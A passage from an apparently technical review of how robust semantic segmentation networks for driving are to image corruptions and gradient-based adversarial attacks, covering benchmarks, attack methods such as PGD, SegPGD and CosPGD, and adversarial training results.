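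Kamann and Rother noticed that the most harmful corruptions, such as noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, tend to destroy texture, while blur and brightness changes preserve more of it. In a follow-up paper, *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) found support for this explanation. They blended half of the images in each training batch with flat, randomly chosen colours, one for each class. This made texture less reliable and encouraged the networks to use shape. Although these networks were not trained on noisy images, they scored up to 25 points higher than ordinarily trained networks on some noise corruptions. They did better in 74% of all combinations of network and corruption.

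Small changes in architecture also affected robustness. When Kamann and Rother replaced one module of DeepLabv3+ with a version that an automated search had optimised for clean accuracy, the score on clean images rose from 78.6% to 78.8%, but the score on images with Gaussian noise fell from 14.9% to 7.3%.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced Cityscapes-C, made by applying all 15 corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images. Michaelis and colleagues tested object detectors, which draw boxes around cars and people, and scored them by average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects without false alarms. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, fell from 36.4 on clean images to an average of 12.2 on corrupted ones. It kept a third of its score, compared with 60% on the general-purpose PASCAL VOC images. Michaelis and colleagues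 point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for the larger drop.

On PASCAL VOC, the detector kept slightly more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and does great harm.

### How the masks go wrong

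Kamann and Rother found that blur made the networks misclassify more pixels, especially on distant objects, and that the networks missed people or labelled them as riders. In one blurred street scene, DeepLabv3+ labelled riders as pedestrians and large areas of road as pavement. Versions of DeepLabv3+ without the filters that skip pixels often overlooked classes that cover only a small part of the image.

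Other errors affect whole regions. Kamann and colleagues show a network that labels large parts of the road as building when the image contains noise or spatter, an extra corruption that imitates drops of water or mud on the lens. A vehicle that trusted this mask might brake for a building that isn't there. Missing a pedestrian could delay necessary braking, yet it may barely lower the mIoU.

### Newer benchmarks

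Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from the research literature and kept the 32 they judged suitable for driving images. They tested SegFormer, a transformer, on Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-rendered street scenes. Its mean IoU across classes was 66% on unaltered images.

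Sample pairing, which blends two randomly chosen regions of the image, was the most damaging change, reducing the score to 20% at full strength, a loss of 70%. Neither weather nor a camera produces anything like it. Impulse noise reduced the score to 21%, Gaussian noise to 23%, and fog at full strength to 29%. Brightness and contrast changes lowered the score by at most one point and snow by at most ten, although snow had been one of the worst corruptions for Kamann and Rother's convolutional networks. The transformer design may explain the difference, but the images and strength settings also differed.

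Virtual KITTI also includes the same scenes rendered in different weather and lighting. SegFormer scored 36.5% in fog and 38.5% in rain, but its score did not drop in morning, overcast or sunset light. After brief retraining on images with the artificial changes, it scored 52.0% in fog and 65.0% in rain. The retraining images came from an additional street scene, which may explain part of the improvement, since the clear-weather score also rose by 5.5 points. The larger gains in fog and rain suggest that the artificial changes helped too, even though few of them look like weather.

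Lambertenghi and colleagues then applied the changes during closed-loop tests, in which a network's output steers a simulated car and so affects what it sees next. The network, DAVE-2, turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. In one simulator, it completed 96% of its drives under impulse noise but only 30% under snow, the reverse of the pattern for SegFormer. In a second simulator, for which the team retrained DAVE-2, it completed 96% even under snow. The damage a corruption does to a segmentation mask is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a different driving network, and that effect also depends on the simulator.

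*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a video dataset, covers several conditions that the original suite lacks. Aher filmed ten clips of about four seconds each from a car in Michigan, three of them at night. Software then applied 12 corruptions, including rain, glare, underexposure, low light and an obstructed lens, at five severities each. This produced 600 corrupted clips, each aligned pixel by pixel with a clean one. Unlike single photographs, video can show whether a network loses a pedestrian for one frame or for several seconds.

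DRIVE-C has no segmentation labels, so it cannot be used to calculate mIoU. Researchers could compare a network's masks on the clean and corrupted clips, but this would measure consistency and miss errors that occur in both. Aher instead assigns each clip a "sensor health" score, calculated from the severity setting and a weight for each corruption type. A network trained to estimate this score from the images did poorly, with a correlation of 0.34 over all clips. The correlation was 0.77 for underexposure and −0.16 for sensor noise. The health score falls steadily with severity because Aher calculated it from severity, so that decline is not evidence that the five levels match what drivers would encounter.

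### Are the severity levels arbitrary?

The severity levels for these corruptions are largely arbitrary. Kamann and Rother measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2 for Cityscapes images with Gaussian noise at severity 1, where a lower ratio means a noisier image. For PASCAL VOC, the ratio was 18.6 at severity 1 and 12.4 at severity 3, so Cityscapes images at severity 1 are about as noisy as PASCAL VOC images at severity 3. The code that generates the corruptions also changes the scale with image size, and severity 5 for tiny images adds less noise than severity 2 for large ones. In the snow corruption, the factor that enlarges the flakes is 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5 at severities 1 to 5.

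Researchers have set different upper limits on severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. *SwordBench* (2026), an image-classification benchmark, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. Kamann and colleagues excluded noise levels with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10. By the earlier measurements, this leaves only the mildest Gaussian noise for Cityscapes, and DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone still fell from 76.6% to 10.7%. The large drop under noise is therefore not just a result of where the cut-off is set, although the cut-off can change an average considerably.

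One remedy is to match corruptions by how much they change the image. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) does this with structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Each level of its new corruptions has the same structural similarity to the clean image as the corresponding level in the older suite. This makes the two suites comparable, but it carries over any arbitrary choices of strength in the older one. Michaelis and colleagues also found only a weak correlation, 0.48, between structural similarity and how well their detector performed.

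Physical units are a better solution where they exist. In Foggy Cityscapes, severity corresponds to visibility in metres. When Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on this dataset, average precision fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2 at 600 metres' visibility, 25.1 at 300 metres and 18.7 at 150 metres. An engineer can compare these distances with weather records for a planned route, which isn't possible with a label such as "fog, severity 3".

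### Are the images too unrealistic?

Kar and colleagues responded to this objection by making many of the corruptions depend on distance. Their fog follows the optical model above, and their motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones. For photographs without depth measurements, they use another network to estimate the distances. The weaknesses these corruptions exposed correlated well with those found using slower, photorealistic simulation. However, the simulated images were also synthetic, and the main experiments tested estimates of depth and surface orientation, mostly indoors.

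More accurate distances also improve the simulated fog on Cityscapes. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses the human labels to keep the fog's edges aligned with the outlines of objects. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) adds fog to rendered streets, for which every distance is known exactly. The fog looks far more realistic than in Foggy Cityscapes, but the images are no longer based on photographs. Both versions assume fog of uniform density. Sakaridis and colleagues consider this good enough for a stand-in for real fog, but they note that a constant airlight is generally valid only by day, because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly at night.

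Another option is to use generative networks, which learn to repaint a sunny photograph as a foggy or snowy one. Lambertenghi and colleagues considered two kinds and excluded both, because one works only on images similar to its training data and the other adds exaggerated textures and colours. Repainting can also alter the objects in a image, which would make the original labels wrong. Unrealistic images can still be useful for training. When Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images in the style of random paintings, their detector's score on Cityscapes-C rose from 12.2 to 17.2.

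Kamann and Rother thought the original suite lacked realism, so they modelled the camera more closely. Their lens blur, calculated with optical design software, is stronger towards the edges of the image, and their noise model makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones, as in real cameras. Both did much less damage than the cruder versions. DeepLabv3+ lost only 2 points to the lens blur, and scored 50.2% with the camera noise compared with 14.9% with Gaussian noise. But the camera noise was also weaker. Its third level had a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.4 on Cityscapes, which is cleaner than the first level of Gaussian noise. The higher score could therefore be due to weaker noise rather than greater realism, so it doesn't show that the standard suite exaggerates the danger.

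The same results show that an unrealistic corruption can still rank networks usefully. The ranking of the 12 networks under Gaussian noise has a rank correlation of 0.82 with their ranking under camera noise, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking on clean images has a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking under camera noise. Half of the networks are versions of DeepLabv3+, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Even so, the Gaussian noise test would have been a better guide than the clean scores for choosing a network for a noisy camera, although its estimate of DeepLabv3+'s performance was off by about 35 points.

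## Experiments with adversarial perturbations

During training, an optimiser changes a segmentation network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures the network's error. An attacker reuses this calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The attacks in this section are white-box because they need the network's weights and gradients.

### One step or many

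The usual loss is cross-entropy. For pixel i it is Lᵢ = −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and the image's loss L is the average over all pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L holds one number for every value in the image. FGSM uses only their signs, so it raises or lowers nearly every image value by the full budget ε. If the loss were linear, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would increase it more. In a real network, the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a few grey levels away.

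Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α × sign(∇L at xₜ) )

Here α is the step size. The clip function keeps each value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. To steer the network towards a particular mask, the attacker calculates the loss against that mask and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

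In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) presented what they believed was the first rigorous evaluation of adversarial attacks on segmentation networks. They tested eight architectures with maximum perturbations from 0.25 to 32 grey levels, and even the smallest caused errors in every network. Neither PSPNet, the most accurate network on clean images, nor the network with the most parameters was the most robust.

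Oddly, one-step attacks with large budgets did more damage on Cityscapes than repeated ones. With a budget of 32 grey levels, the one-step attack FGSM left PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean score on Cityscapes, but 27.9% on the general-purpose PASCAL VOC images. Bär and colleagues later also found one-step attacks more damaging with ICNet. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the dataset was responsible. However, any image that a one-step attack can produce is also within the repeated attack's budget, so the repeated attacks had not found the worst image. They used few steps, only ten for a budget of 8 grey levels.

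### Why segmentation needs its own attacks

An attack on an image classifier can stop once the image is misclassified, but a segmentation network labels every pixel, and plain PGD keeps trying to increase the loss on pixels that are already wrong. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class has size 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to that class at pixel i. This is 0.1 for a correctly labelled pixel with pᵢ = 0.9, and 0.99 for a pixel that the attack has already pushed down to pᵢ = 0.01. Other things being equal, the second pixel therefore has about ten times as much influence on the next step, even though making it more wrong doesn't help the attacker.

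Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into two parts and weighted them differently:

L = (1 − λ) × (sum of Lᵢ over correct pixels) + λ × (sum of Lᵢ over wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

Both sums are divided by the number of pixels. Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only correctly classified pixels count. At step 6 of a ten-step attack, λ is 0.25 and a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one. By the last step the weights are almost equal. Ignoring the wrong pixels throughout works less well, because some of them return to the correct class when the attack stops targeting them.

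SegPGD treats a pixel that is barely correct in the same way as one that is certainly correct. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this switch with a smooth weight:

L = sum over all pixels of cos(Pᵢ, Yᵢ) × Lᵢ

Pᵢ is the vector of class probabilities at pixel i, and Yᵢ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight is the cosine between them, which equals the probability of the correct class divided by the Euclidean length of Pᵢ. With two classes, a pixel at 90% for the correct class gets a weight of 0.99 and a pixel at 10% gets 0.11. The weight changes gradually as the pixel's prediction flips, and no schedule is needed.

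In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, on PASCAL VOC, PGD reduced mIoU to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7%, and CosPGD to almost zero after 100 steps. The choice of attack could also change which network looked more robust. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 under three steps of SegPGD but less robust under five or more. Under CosPGD, it looked less robust even at three steps.

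Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), however, found CosPGD weaker than SegPGD in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. They ran both attacks for 300 steps at 18 combinations of network and perturbation budget, and CosPGD left more pixels correctly classified in all 18. Their networks, optimisation settings and numbers of steps differed from those of Agnihotri and colleagues, so neither attack can be assumed to be stronger on a new network.

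### What attacks do to driving networks

For networks with standard training, the choice between these attacks hardly matters at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, or 8 grey levels. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on Cityscapes and attacked it with plain PGD. Its mIoU fell from 74.0% to 1.0% after ten steps and 0.3% after 100. DeepLabV3's fell from 73.8% to 1.1% and 0.4%. The much stronger Gaussian noise in Kamann and Rother's experiments still left DeepLabv3+ with an mIoU of 14.9%.

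The collapse extends beyond older convolutional networks. With 20 steps at 8/255, almost all of the networks in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, including transformers, scored close to zero. The paper concludes that the attacks were too strong to show any relationship between adversarial robustness and other qualities.

Very different kinds of mask can produce a low score. Untargeted attacks often produce a patchwork that a simple plausibility check might reject. A steered attack is more worrying because its output can look like an ordinary street. Bär and colleagues made ICNet erase the cars from another scene in the same way as the pedestrians described earlier. They also describe an attack that imposes the mask of a different scene. This attack suits only a stationary vehicle, because a fixed mask would soon look wrong from a moving one. Filling each erased object with its nearest neighbouring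 class avoids this problem, since the false mask changes with the real street.

These attacks need a separate calculation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images. Bär and colleagues used Fast Feature Fool, which needs no photographs and searches for a pattern that strongly activates every layer of the network. They added one pattern, limited to 10 grey levels, to four Cityscapes images. Pedestrians and cars disappeared from ICNet's output in all four, although the masks looked much less realistic than those from the steered attack.

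### Scores fall as attacks get stronger

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network to label attacked images correctly. In 2022 it seemed to work for road scenes. The table shows the mIoU (%) that Gu and colleagues measured for PSPNet on Cityscapes at 8/255. Each row names the attack used in training; DDC-AT is an earlier method that adds extra branches to the network.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
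|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| DDC-AT | 71.9 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3 | 28.8 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

A network trained with three steps of PGD appears more robust than one trained with seven when both are tested with a ten-step PGD attack. With 100 steps, the three-step network loses nearly all its accuracy, while the seven-step network loses little more than it did with ten. A weak attack can therefore rank networks incorrectly as well as overstate their robustness.

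In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) were suspicious of the clean scores in this table. Image classifiers usually lose clean accuracy when they gain adversarial robustness, but these segmentation networks seemed to have lost almost none. The team attacked 22 adversarially trained networks with ten methods and kept the most successful result for each image. The next table gives their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, again at 8/255.

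| Training | Share of adversarial images in training | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU under attack (%) | Pixel accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 66.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 63.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | Half | 61.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD | Half | 59.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | All | 32.7 | 16.4 | 51.5 |
| SegPGD | All | 31.2 | 20.3 | 69.8 |

The clean scores are lower than in the first table partly because Halmosi and colleagues halved the width and height of the images. For DDC-AT, both teams tested the networks released by its developers, so the fall from 13.0% to almost zero is mostly due to stronger attacks. The comparison is less direct for SegPGD. Gu and colleagues' networks were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own versions, and they did not run the ten attacks on the two seven-step networks in the first table.

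No single attack would have been enough to assess robustness. Against DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT, one of the ten attacks left the average per-image score at 45.3%, close to the clean 49.6%, while another reduced it to 0.6%. Testing with only the first attack would have made the network appear robust. The most effective attack also varied from network to network.

Croce and colleagues built a smaller set of attacks, called SEA, to avoid wasting effort on pixels the network already misclassifies. One attack leaves these pixels out of the loss. Another does the same but divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The third replaces cross-entropy with a measure whose gradient fades to zero as the prediction for a pixel gets worse. Each attack starts with twice the permitted perturbation size, drops to one and a half times,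 and finishes within the limit, which helps when the search gets stuck.

A network trained on PASCAL VOC against perturbations of 4/255 had almost the same mIoU under SegPGD and SEA at that budget, 64.8% and 64.9%. At 8/255 its mIoU was 41.4% under SegPGD and 34.6% under SEA, and at 12/255 it was 15.8% and 5.5%. A weaker attack such as SegPGD may thus be adequate within the budget that the network was trained for but overstate its robustness at larger budgets.

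A network can also look robust because the attack does not fit its design. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, Mask2Former does slightly better than other networks under PGD, which the paper attributes to its being harder to attack rather than more robust. Its design provides no separate loss for each pixel, so SegPGD and CosPGD cannot be applied without rebuilding the network. On the general-purpose ADE20K images, a longer PGD attack with a budget of only 2/255 reduced Mask2Former to 0.35% and SegFormer to 3.8%.

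Defences that clean the image can also fail against attacks designed to defeat them. Bär and colleagues recovered much of ICNet's output by smoothing the attacked images and replacing small patches with similar ones from clean photographs, but they warn that other researchers have broken comparable defences with such attacks. Arnab and colleagues found that rescaling or otherwise transforming an attacked image made the networks much more robust. The benefit became marginal once the attack accounted for the transformation.

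### What adversarial training costs

For each batch of images, adversarial training uses an attack to search for the perturbations that increase the loss most, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. An attack with k steps makes training take about k + 1 times as much computation, so researchers are tempted to use short attacks. This is a bigger problem for segmentation than for classification, because a short attack changes the predicted class of only some of the pixels.

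Adversarial training can severely reduce clean accuracy on Cityscapes. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, PSPNet lost about half of its clean score when all its training images were adversarial. Training DeepLabV3 entirely on SegPGD images lowered its clean score from 67.0% to 33.3%, and it scored 20.7% under attack. This is a poor tradeoff for a carmaker, since the network does worse in ordinary driving than an ordinarily trained one and still performs poorly under attack.

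The lower scores on clean images may result more from the training method than from robustness. Most segmentation networks start from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues used a backbone that had been adversarially trained on that task. After adversarial training on PASCAL VOC with two attack steps and 50 passes through the training images, a network with an ordinary backbone scored 77.4% on clean images but 0.1% under perturbations of size 4/255. With the robust backbone, the scores were 75.9% and 60.8%. The PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained entirely on SegPGD images, also on PASCAL VOC, scored only 23.3% on clean images.

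The method did less well on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. The robust network scored 31.7% on clean images, 17.2% under attack at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255. A network with almost no robustness at 4/255 scored 36.4% on clean images. Croce and colleagues did not report results for Cityscapes, whose street scenes also contain many small objects, so the small loss on PASCAL VOC may not carry over to driving.

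Even on PASCAL VOC, the usual average hides a weakness on small objects. When Halmosi and colleagues tested one of these networks at 8/255, its mIoU was 32.8% calculated the usual way, with pixel counts added up over all images, but 13.2% when they scored each image separately and averaged the results. The attacks had removed small objects from the network's predictions but left large ones mostly intact. In one example, most of a large bird remained while small birds vanished. The two methods gave similar results for the networks trained on Cityscapes, but there the gap between 69.8% pixel accuracy and 20.3% mIoU suggests that mainly big classes such as road survive.

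Progress since then has been limited. In 2025, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* still used DDC-AT and the network from Croce and colleagues as its examples of adversarially trained segmentation, and reported that a significant gap remained between clean and attacked performance. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), Song, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with an attack that starts at sensitive pixels, chosen by the network's confidence, and spreads to pixels where the network is more confident. They report that this makes networks more robust than existing methods do.

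Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy in related tasks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) examines two networks that recognise where a photograph was taken. Conventional adversarial training reduced their clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes through the training data. A modified method kept the loss below 5 points while substantially improving robustness.

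### Nobody on the road can alter single pixels

The practical objection to all these experiments is that the attacker has to know the network's weights, intercept the images between the camera and the network, and change millions of values in every frame. The calculation is also slow compared with a camera's rate of perhaps 20 frames a second. Even at ICNet's top speed of 26 images a second, the 100 forward passes of a 100-step attack would take nearly four seconds per frame, not including the time to compute gradients.

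An intruder with this much access would also have easier options, such as replaying an old recording or switching the camera off. Making the perturbation invisible would help little, because nobody watches the images as the car drives. Attackers without the weights could compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers. Arnab and colleagues note that repeated-step attacks tend to transfer poorly, though Gu and colleagues cite later work that made transfer easier.

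Bär and colleagues accept that calculating a new perturbation for every frame is hard, so they consider universal ones. They also suggest that an attacker could gain access through images shared between vehicles. Printed patches need no access to the car's electronics, but they are a different attack with different limits. These possibilities do not make invisible changes to whole images a likely cause of crashes.

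Many researchers also use the attacks to study what a network has learned. Agnihotri and colleagues describe them as a tool for gauging the quality of that learning, for example whether the network relies on shortcuts. Halmosi and colleagues regard the vulnerability as evidence of fundamental flaws in the features that networks use. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice.

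This answers the objection about access well, but a robustness test also has to distinguish between networks. At 8/255, nearly every ordinarily trained network scores zero. Smaller budgets restore the differences. Croce and colleagues' ordinarily trained network scored 77.2% on clean PASCAL VOC images, 36.9% with a budget of a quarter of a grey level, 8.6% with half a level and 0.6% with one level. However, rounding to whole grey levels would erase a change of a quarter of a level. Tests at the budgets that best separate ordinary networks therefore measure sensitivity to images that a standard 8-bit camera could not produce.

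## Experiments that put the same networks through both tests

The experiments described so far tested corruptions and attacks on different networks, often with images of different sizes, so they can't show whether a network that performs well in noise or fog also resists attacks. That requires running both tests on the same trained networks. Of the studies that do this, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers the most networks. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller comparison, on road scenes only, in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*.

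### 76 networks and two worst-case scores

The segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports 2,052 evaluations of 76 trained networks, ranging from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). Of these, 26 combinations of architecture and backbone were trained on Cityscapes, and the rest on ADE20K and PASCAL VOC. The benchmark scores the networks on clean validation images, on the same images with each of the 15 common corruptions at severity 3, and under 20-step PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD attacks.

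Two scores condense these results. The Reliability Measure (ReM) is a network's lowest mIoU under the three attacks. The Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) is its lowest mIoU under the 15 corruptions:

ReM = min mIoU(f, a), with a one of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD

GAM = min mIoU(f, c), with c one of the 15 corruptions at severity 3

The paper calls both scores worst cases, but only ReM uses an optimiser to search for a damaging change to each image separately. For GAM, the program adds ordinary random noise or simulated fog to all the images, without any such search, and takes the lowest score that any corruption type produces over the whole dataset.

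Taking the minimum also throws away most of the results. In Kamann and Rother's table above, GSCNN's lowest score is 5.5% (in Gaussian noise) and ICNet's is 6.3% (in snow). By the GAM rule, ICNet would look slightly more robust, although GSCNN scored 67.9% in fog and ICNet only 27.3%. Such cases may be uncommon. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found a very high correlation between GAM and the mean over all 15 corruptions for networks trained on Cityscapes, and both scores also correlated with accuracy on ACDC.

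A minimum is least useful when one of the tests is too hard for every network. The object-detection half of the benchmark adds eight depth-based corruptions, and the detectors fail almost completely under simulated fog and two kinds of motion blur. Their GAM values are so low that they support hardly any conclusions, even though the detectors score reasonably under most of the other corruptions.

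### Attacks that leave no ranking

The attack scores for segmentation have the same problem. Almost every network scores near zero with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the scores vary too little to correlate with anything. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

The benchmark also uses an ℓ2 budget, which preserves more of the differences between networks. The paper gives this budget as 64, which presumably means 64/255, or about 0.25 on the scale from 0 (black) to 1, because its code example writes 8 for a budget of 8/255. The step size of 0.1 fits this reading, since 20 such steps could not cover a distance of 64.

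If so, the two attacks differ greatly in strength as well as in norm. On a full-size Cityscapes image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 79, about 300 times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget is close to the distance of 0.23 in the earlier noise example, so it allows only a tiny change. This smaller budget is the most likely reason the paper reports that segmentation networks are slightly more robust to ℓ2 attacks than to ℓ∞ attacks.

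Even the ℓ2 scores were not measured the same way for every network. Mask2Former's ReM comes from PGD alone, because the other two attacks do not fit its design. The main text cites Mask2Former's higher robustness as a sign that a bigger network is not necessarily more robust, which conflicts with the appendix's explanation that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack. Any correlation that includes Mask2Former mixes scores from tests of different strength.

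### How strong is the remaining link?

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes its ℓ2 result inconsistently. One passage of the main text describes the correlation between ReM and GAM as positive but not strong, and the appendix likewise describes it as not high. The summary table and a later passage of the main text instead report a strong positive correlation between clean accuracy, attack robustness and corruption robustness, except under ℓ∞ attacks. None of these passages gives a coefficient. The weaker wording is safer to rely on because it comes from the detailed discussion of the plots and fits the paper's advice that each kind of robustness needs its own deliberate work.

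Clean accuracy could explain a weak link by itself. The paper finds a strong correlation between clean mIoU and ℓ2 attack robustness, and some correlation between clean mIoU and GAM. Suppose, for example, that these correlations were 0.8 and 0.5. If the two robustness scores had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, simply because better networks tend to do better on everything. The usual correction is the partial correlation:

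r(ReM, GAM | clean) = (r(ReM, GAM) − r(ReM, clean) × r(GAM, clean)) / √((1 − r(ReM, clean)²)(1 − r(GAM, clean)²))

In this example it equals zero, so an engineer who already knows a network's clean score would learn nothing about its corruption robustness from the attack results. The benchmark's evaluations are public, so anyone could calculate the real value.

The evidence is weaker still for driving, because the main plots use ADE20K, which covers many kinds of scene. The paper compares results on ADE20K and Cityscapes for networks trained on each dataset. Clean scores agree closely between the two datasets, but robustness to ℓ2 attacks correlates only weakly between them, as does robustness to corruptions. A network design that is robust on ADE20K may therefore not be among the robust ones on road scenes. On Cityscapes, scores under different attacks correlate strongly, except where CosPGD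 at 8/255 has reduced all scores to zero. Larger networks also tend slightly to do better under most corruptions, with DeepLabv3+ on a ResNet-18 backbone as an exception.

The same caution applies to the finding that transformer backbones are much more robust to corruptions than convolutional ones. The paper lists InternImage, one of the networks that do best under corruption, as a transformer backbone. But InternImage is built from deformable convolutions, filters that can shift the positions they read from. If it is counted as a convolutional network, the advantage of transformers shrinks.

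de Jorge (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, points to another explanation. This study compared three transformer-based networks and one based on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, with older networks on ResNet backbones. As the test images became less like Cityscapes, all the recent networks kept much more of their accuracy than the ResNet ones, whether or not they were transformers. Comparisons between "transformers" and "convolutional networks" often also compare new designs and training methods with old ones.

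### Altering only part of the image

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues altered only part of each image, much as low sun or a drop of water can obscure part of a camera's view. A segmentation network may use the clean surroundings to identify what lies in the damaged area, but errors may also spread from the damaged area into the surroundings.

The team describes the altered area by a mask M, which is 1 at altered pixels and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is

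x_M = M × c(x) + (1 − M) × x

where c is a corruption or an attack. If the image has N pixels, of which S are altered, the accuracies inside and outside the altered area are

A_in = (1/S) × Σ Mᵢ × [fᵢ(x_M) = yᵢ]

A_out = (1/(N − S)) × Σ (1 − Mᵢ) × [fᵢ(x_M) = yᵢ]

The square bracket equals 1 if the network labels pixel i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the team averages the results over all images. If 500 of 1,000 pixels are altered, and the network correctly labels 200 of these and 450 of the others, then A_in is 40%, A_out is 90% and ordinary pixel accuracy is 65%. A second network that labels 325 pixels correctly in each group would have the same pixel accuracy, but much more of the damage would spread to the unaltered pixels.

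The study tests 14 networks on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which the team shrank to save computation. Twelve are mainly convolutional: three versions each of BiSeNet and PIDNet, two each of DDRNet and DeepLabv3, and one each of ICNet and PSPNet. The other two are SegFormer-B0 and SegFormer-B1, the two smallest of SegFormer's six sizes.

For the corruption tests, software divided each image into 256 by 256 pixel squares and altered each square with 50% probability. It chose new squares for every image, and the team averaged the results over five runs. The next table gives accuracy (%) at severity 5 for seven of the networks, inside and outside the altered squares.

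| Network | Clean | Noise, in | Noise, out | Snow, in | Snow, out | Brightness, in | Brightness, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 | 21.1 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 34.8 | 73.0 | 19.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
| BiSeNet-ResNet101 | 82.3 | 22.4 | 70.7 | 19.8 | 68.2 | 53.7 | 74.1 |
| DDRNet23 | 83.2 | 13.7 | 59.8 | 18.5 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 72.5 |
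| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 | 59.8 | 11.6 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 71.6 |
| DeepLabv3-ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 22.3 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| DeepLabv3-MobileNet | 76.7 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 69.4 |

The formulas weight every pixel equally, but the reported scores seem to be averages over classes, which would give small classes more influence than the formulas imply. The column heading in the original table is "MAcc", and the clean scores are lower than the pixel accuracy of Cityscapes networks, which is usually well above 90%.

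The largest difference is in how far the damage spreads. With severe noise on about half of the image, SegFormer-B1 loses only 3 points in the untouched half, while DeepLabv3-ResNet, which is almost as accurate on clean images, loses more than 22. DDRNet23, which has the best clean score of all 14 networks, loses 23. The convolutional networks also differ a lot among themselves. BiSeNet-ResNet101 loses less than 12 points, which is closer to SegFormer-B0's loss than to DeepLabv3-ResNet's.

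The SegFormers have a clear advantage inside the altered squares only when the alteration is noise. DeepLabv3-MobileNet is the most accurate of all 14 networks inside the snowy squares at every reported severity. Inside the brightened squares, the best network is DDRNet23 at severity 1, DeepLabv3-ResNet at severity 3 and SegFormer-B1 at severity 5. Attention to the clean surroundings may help a network handle noise, but it seems to help less with thick artificial snow.

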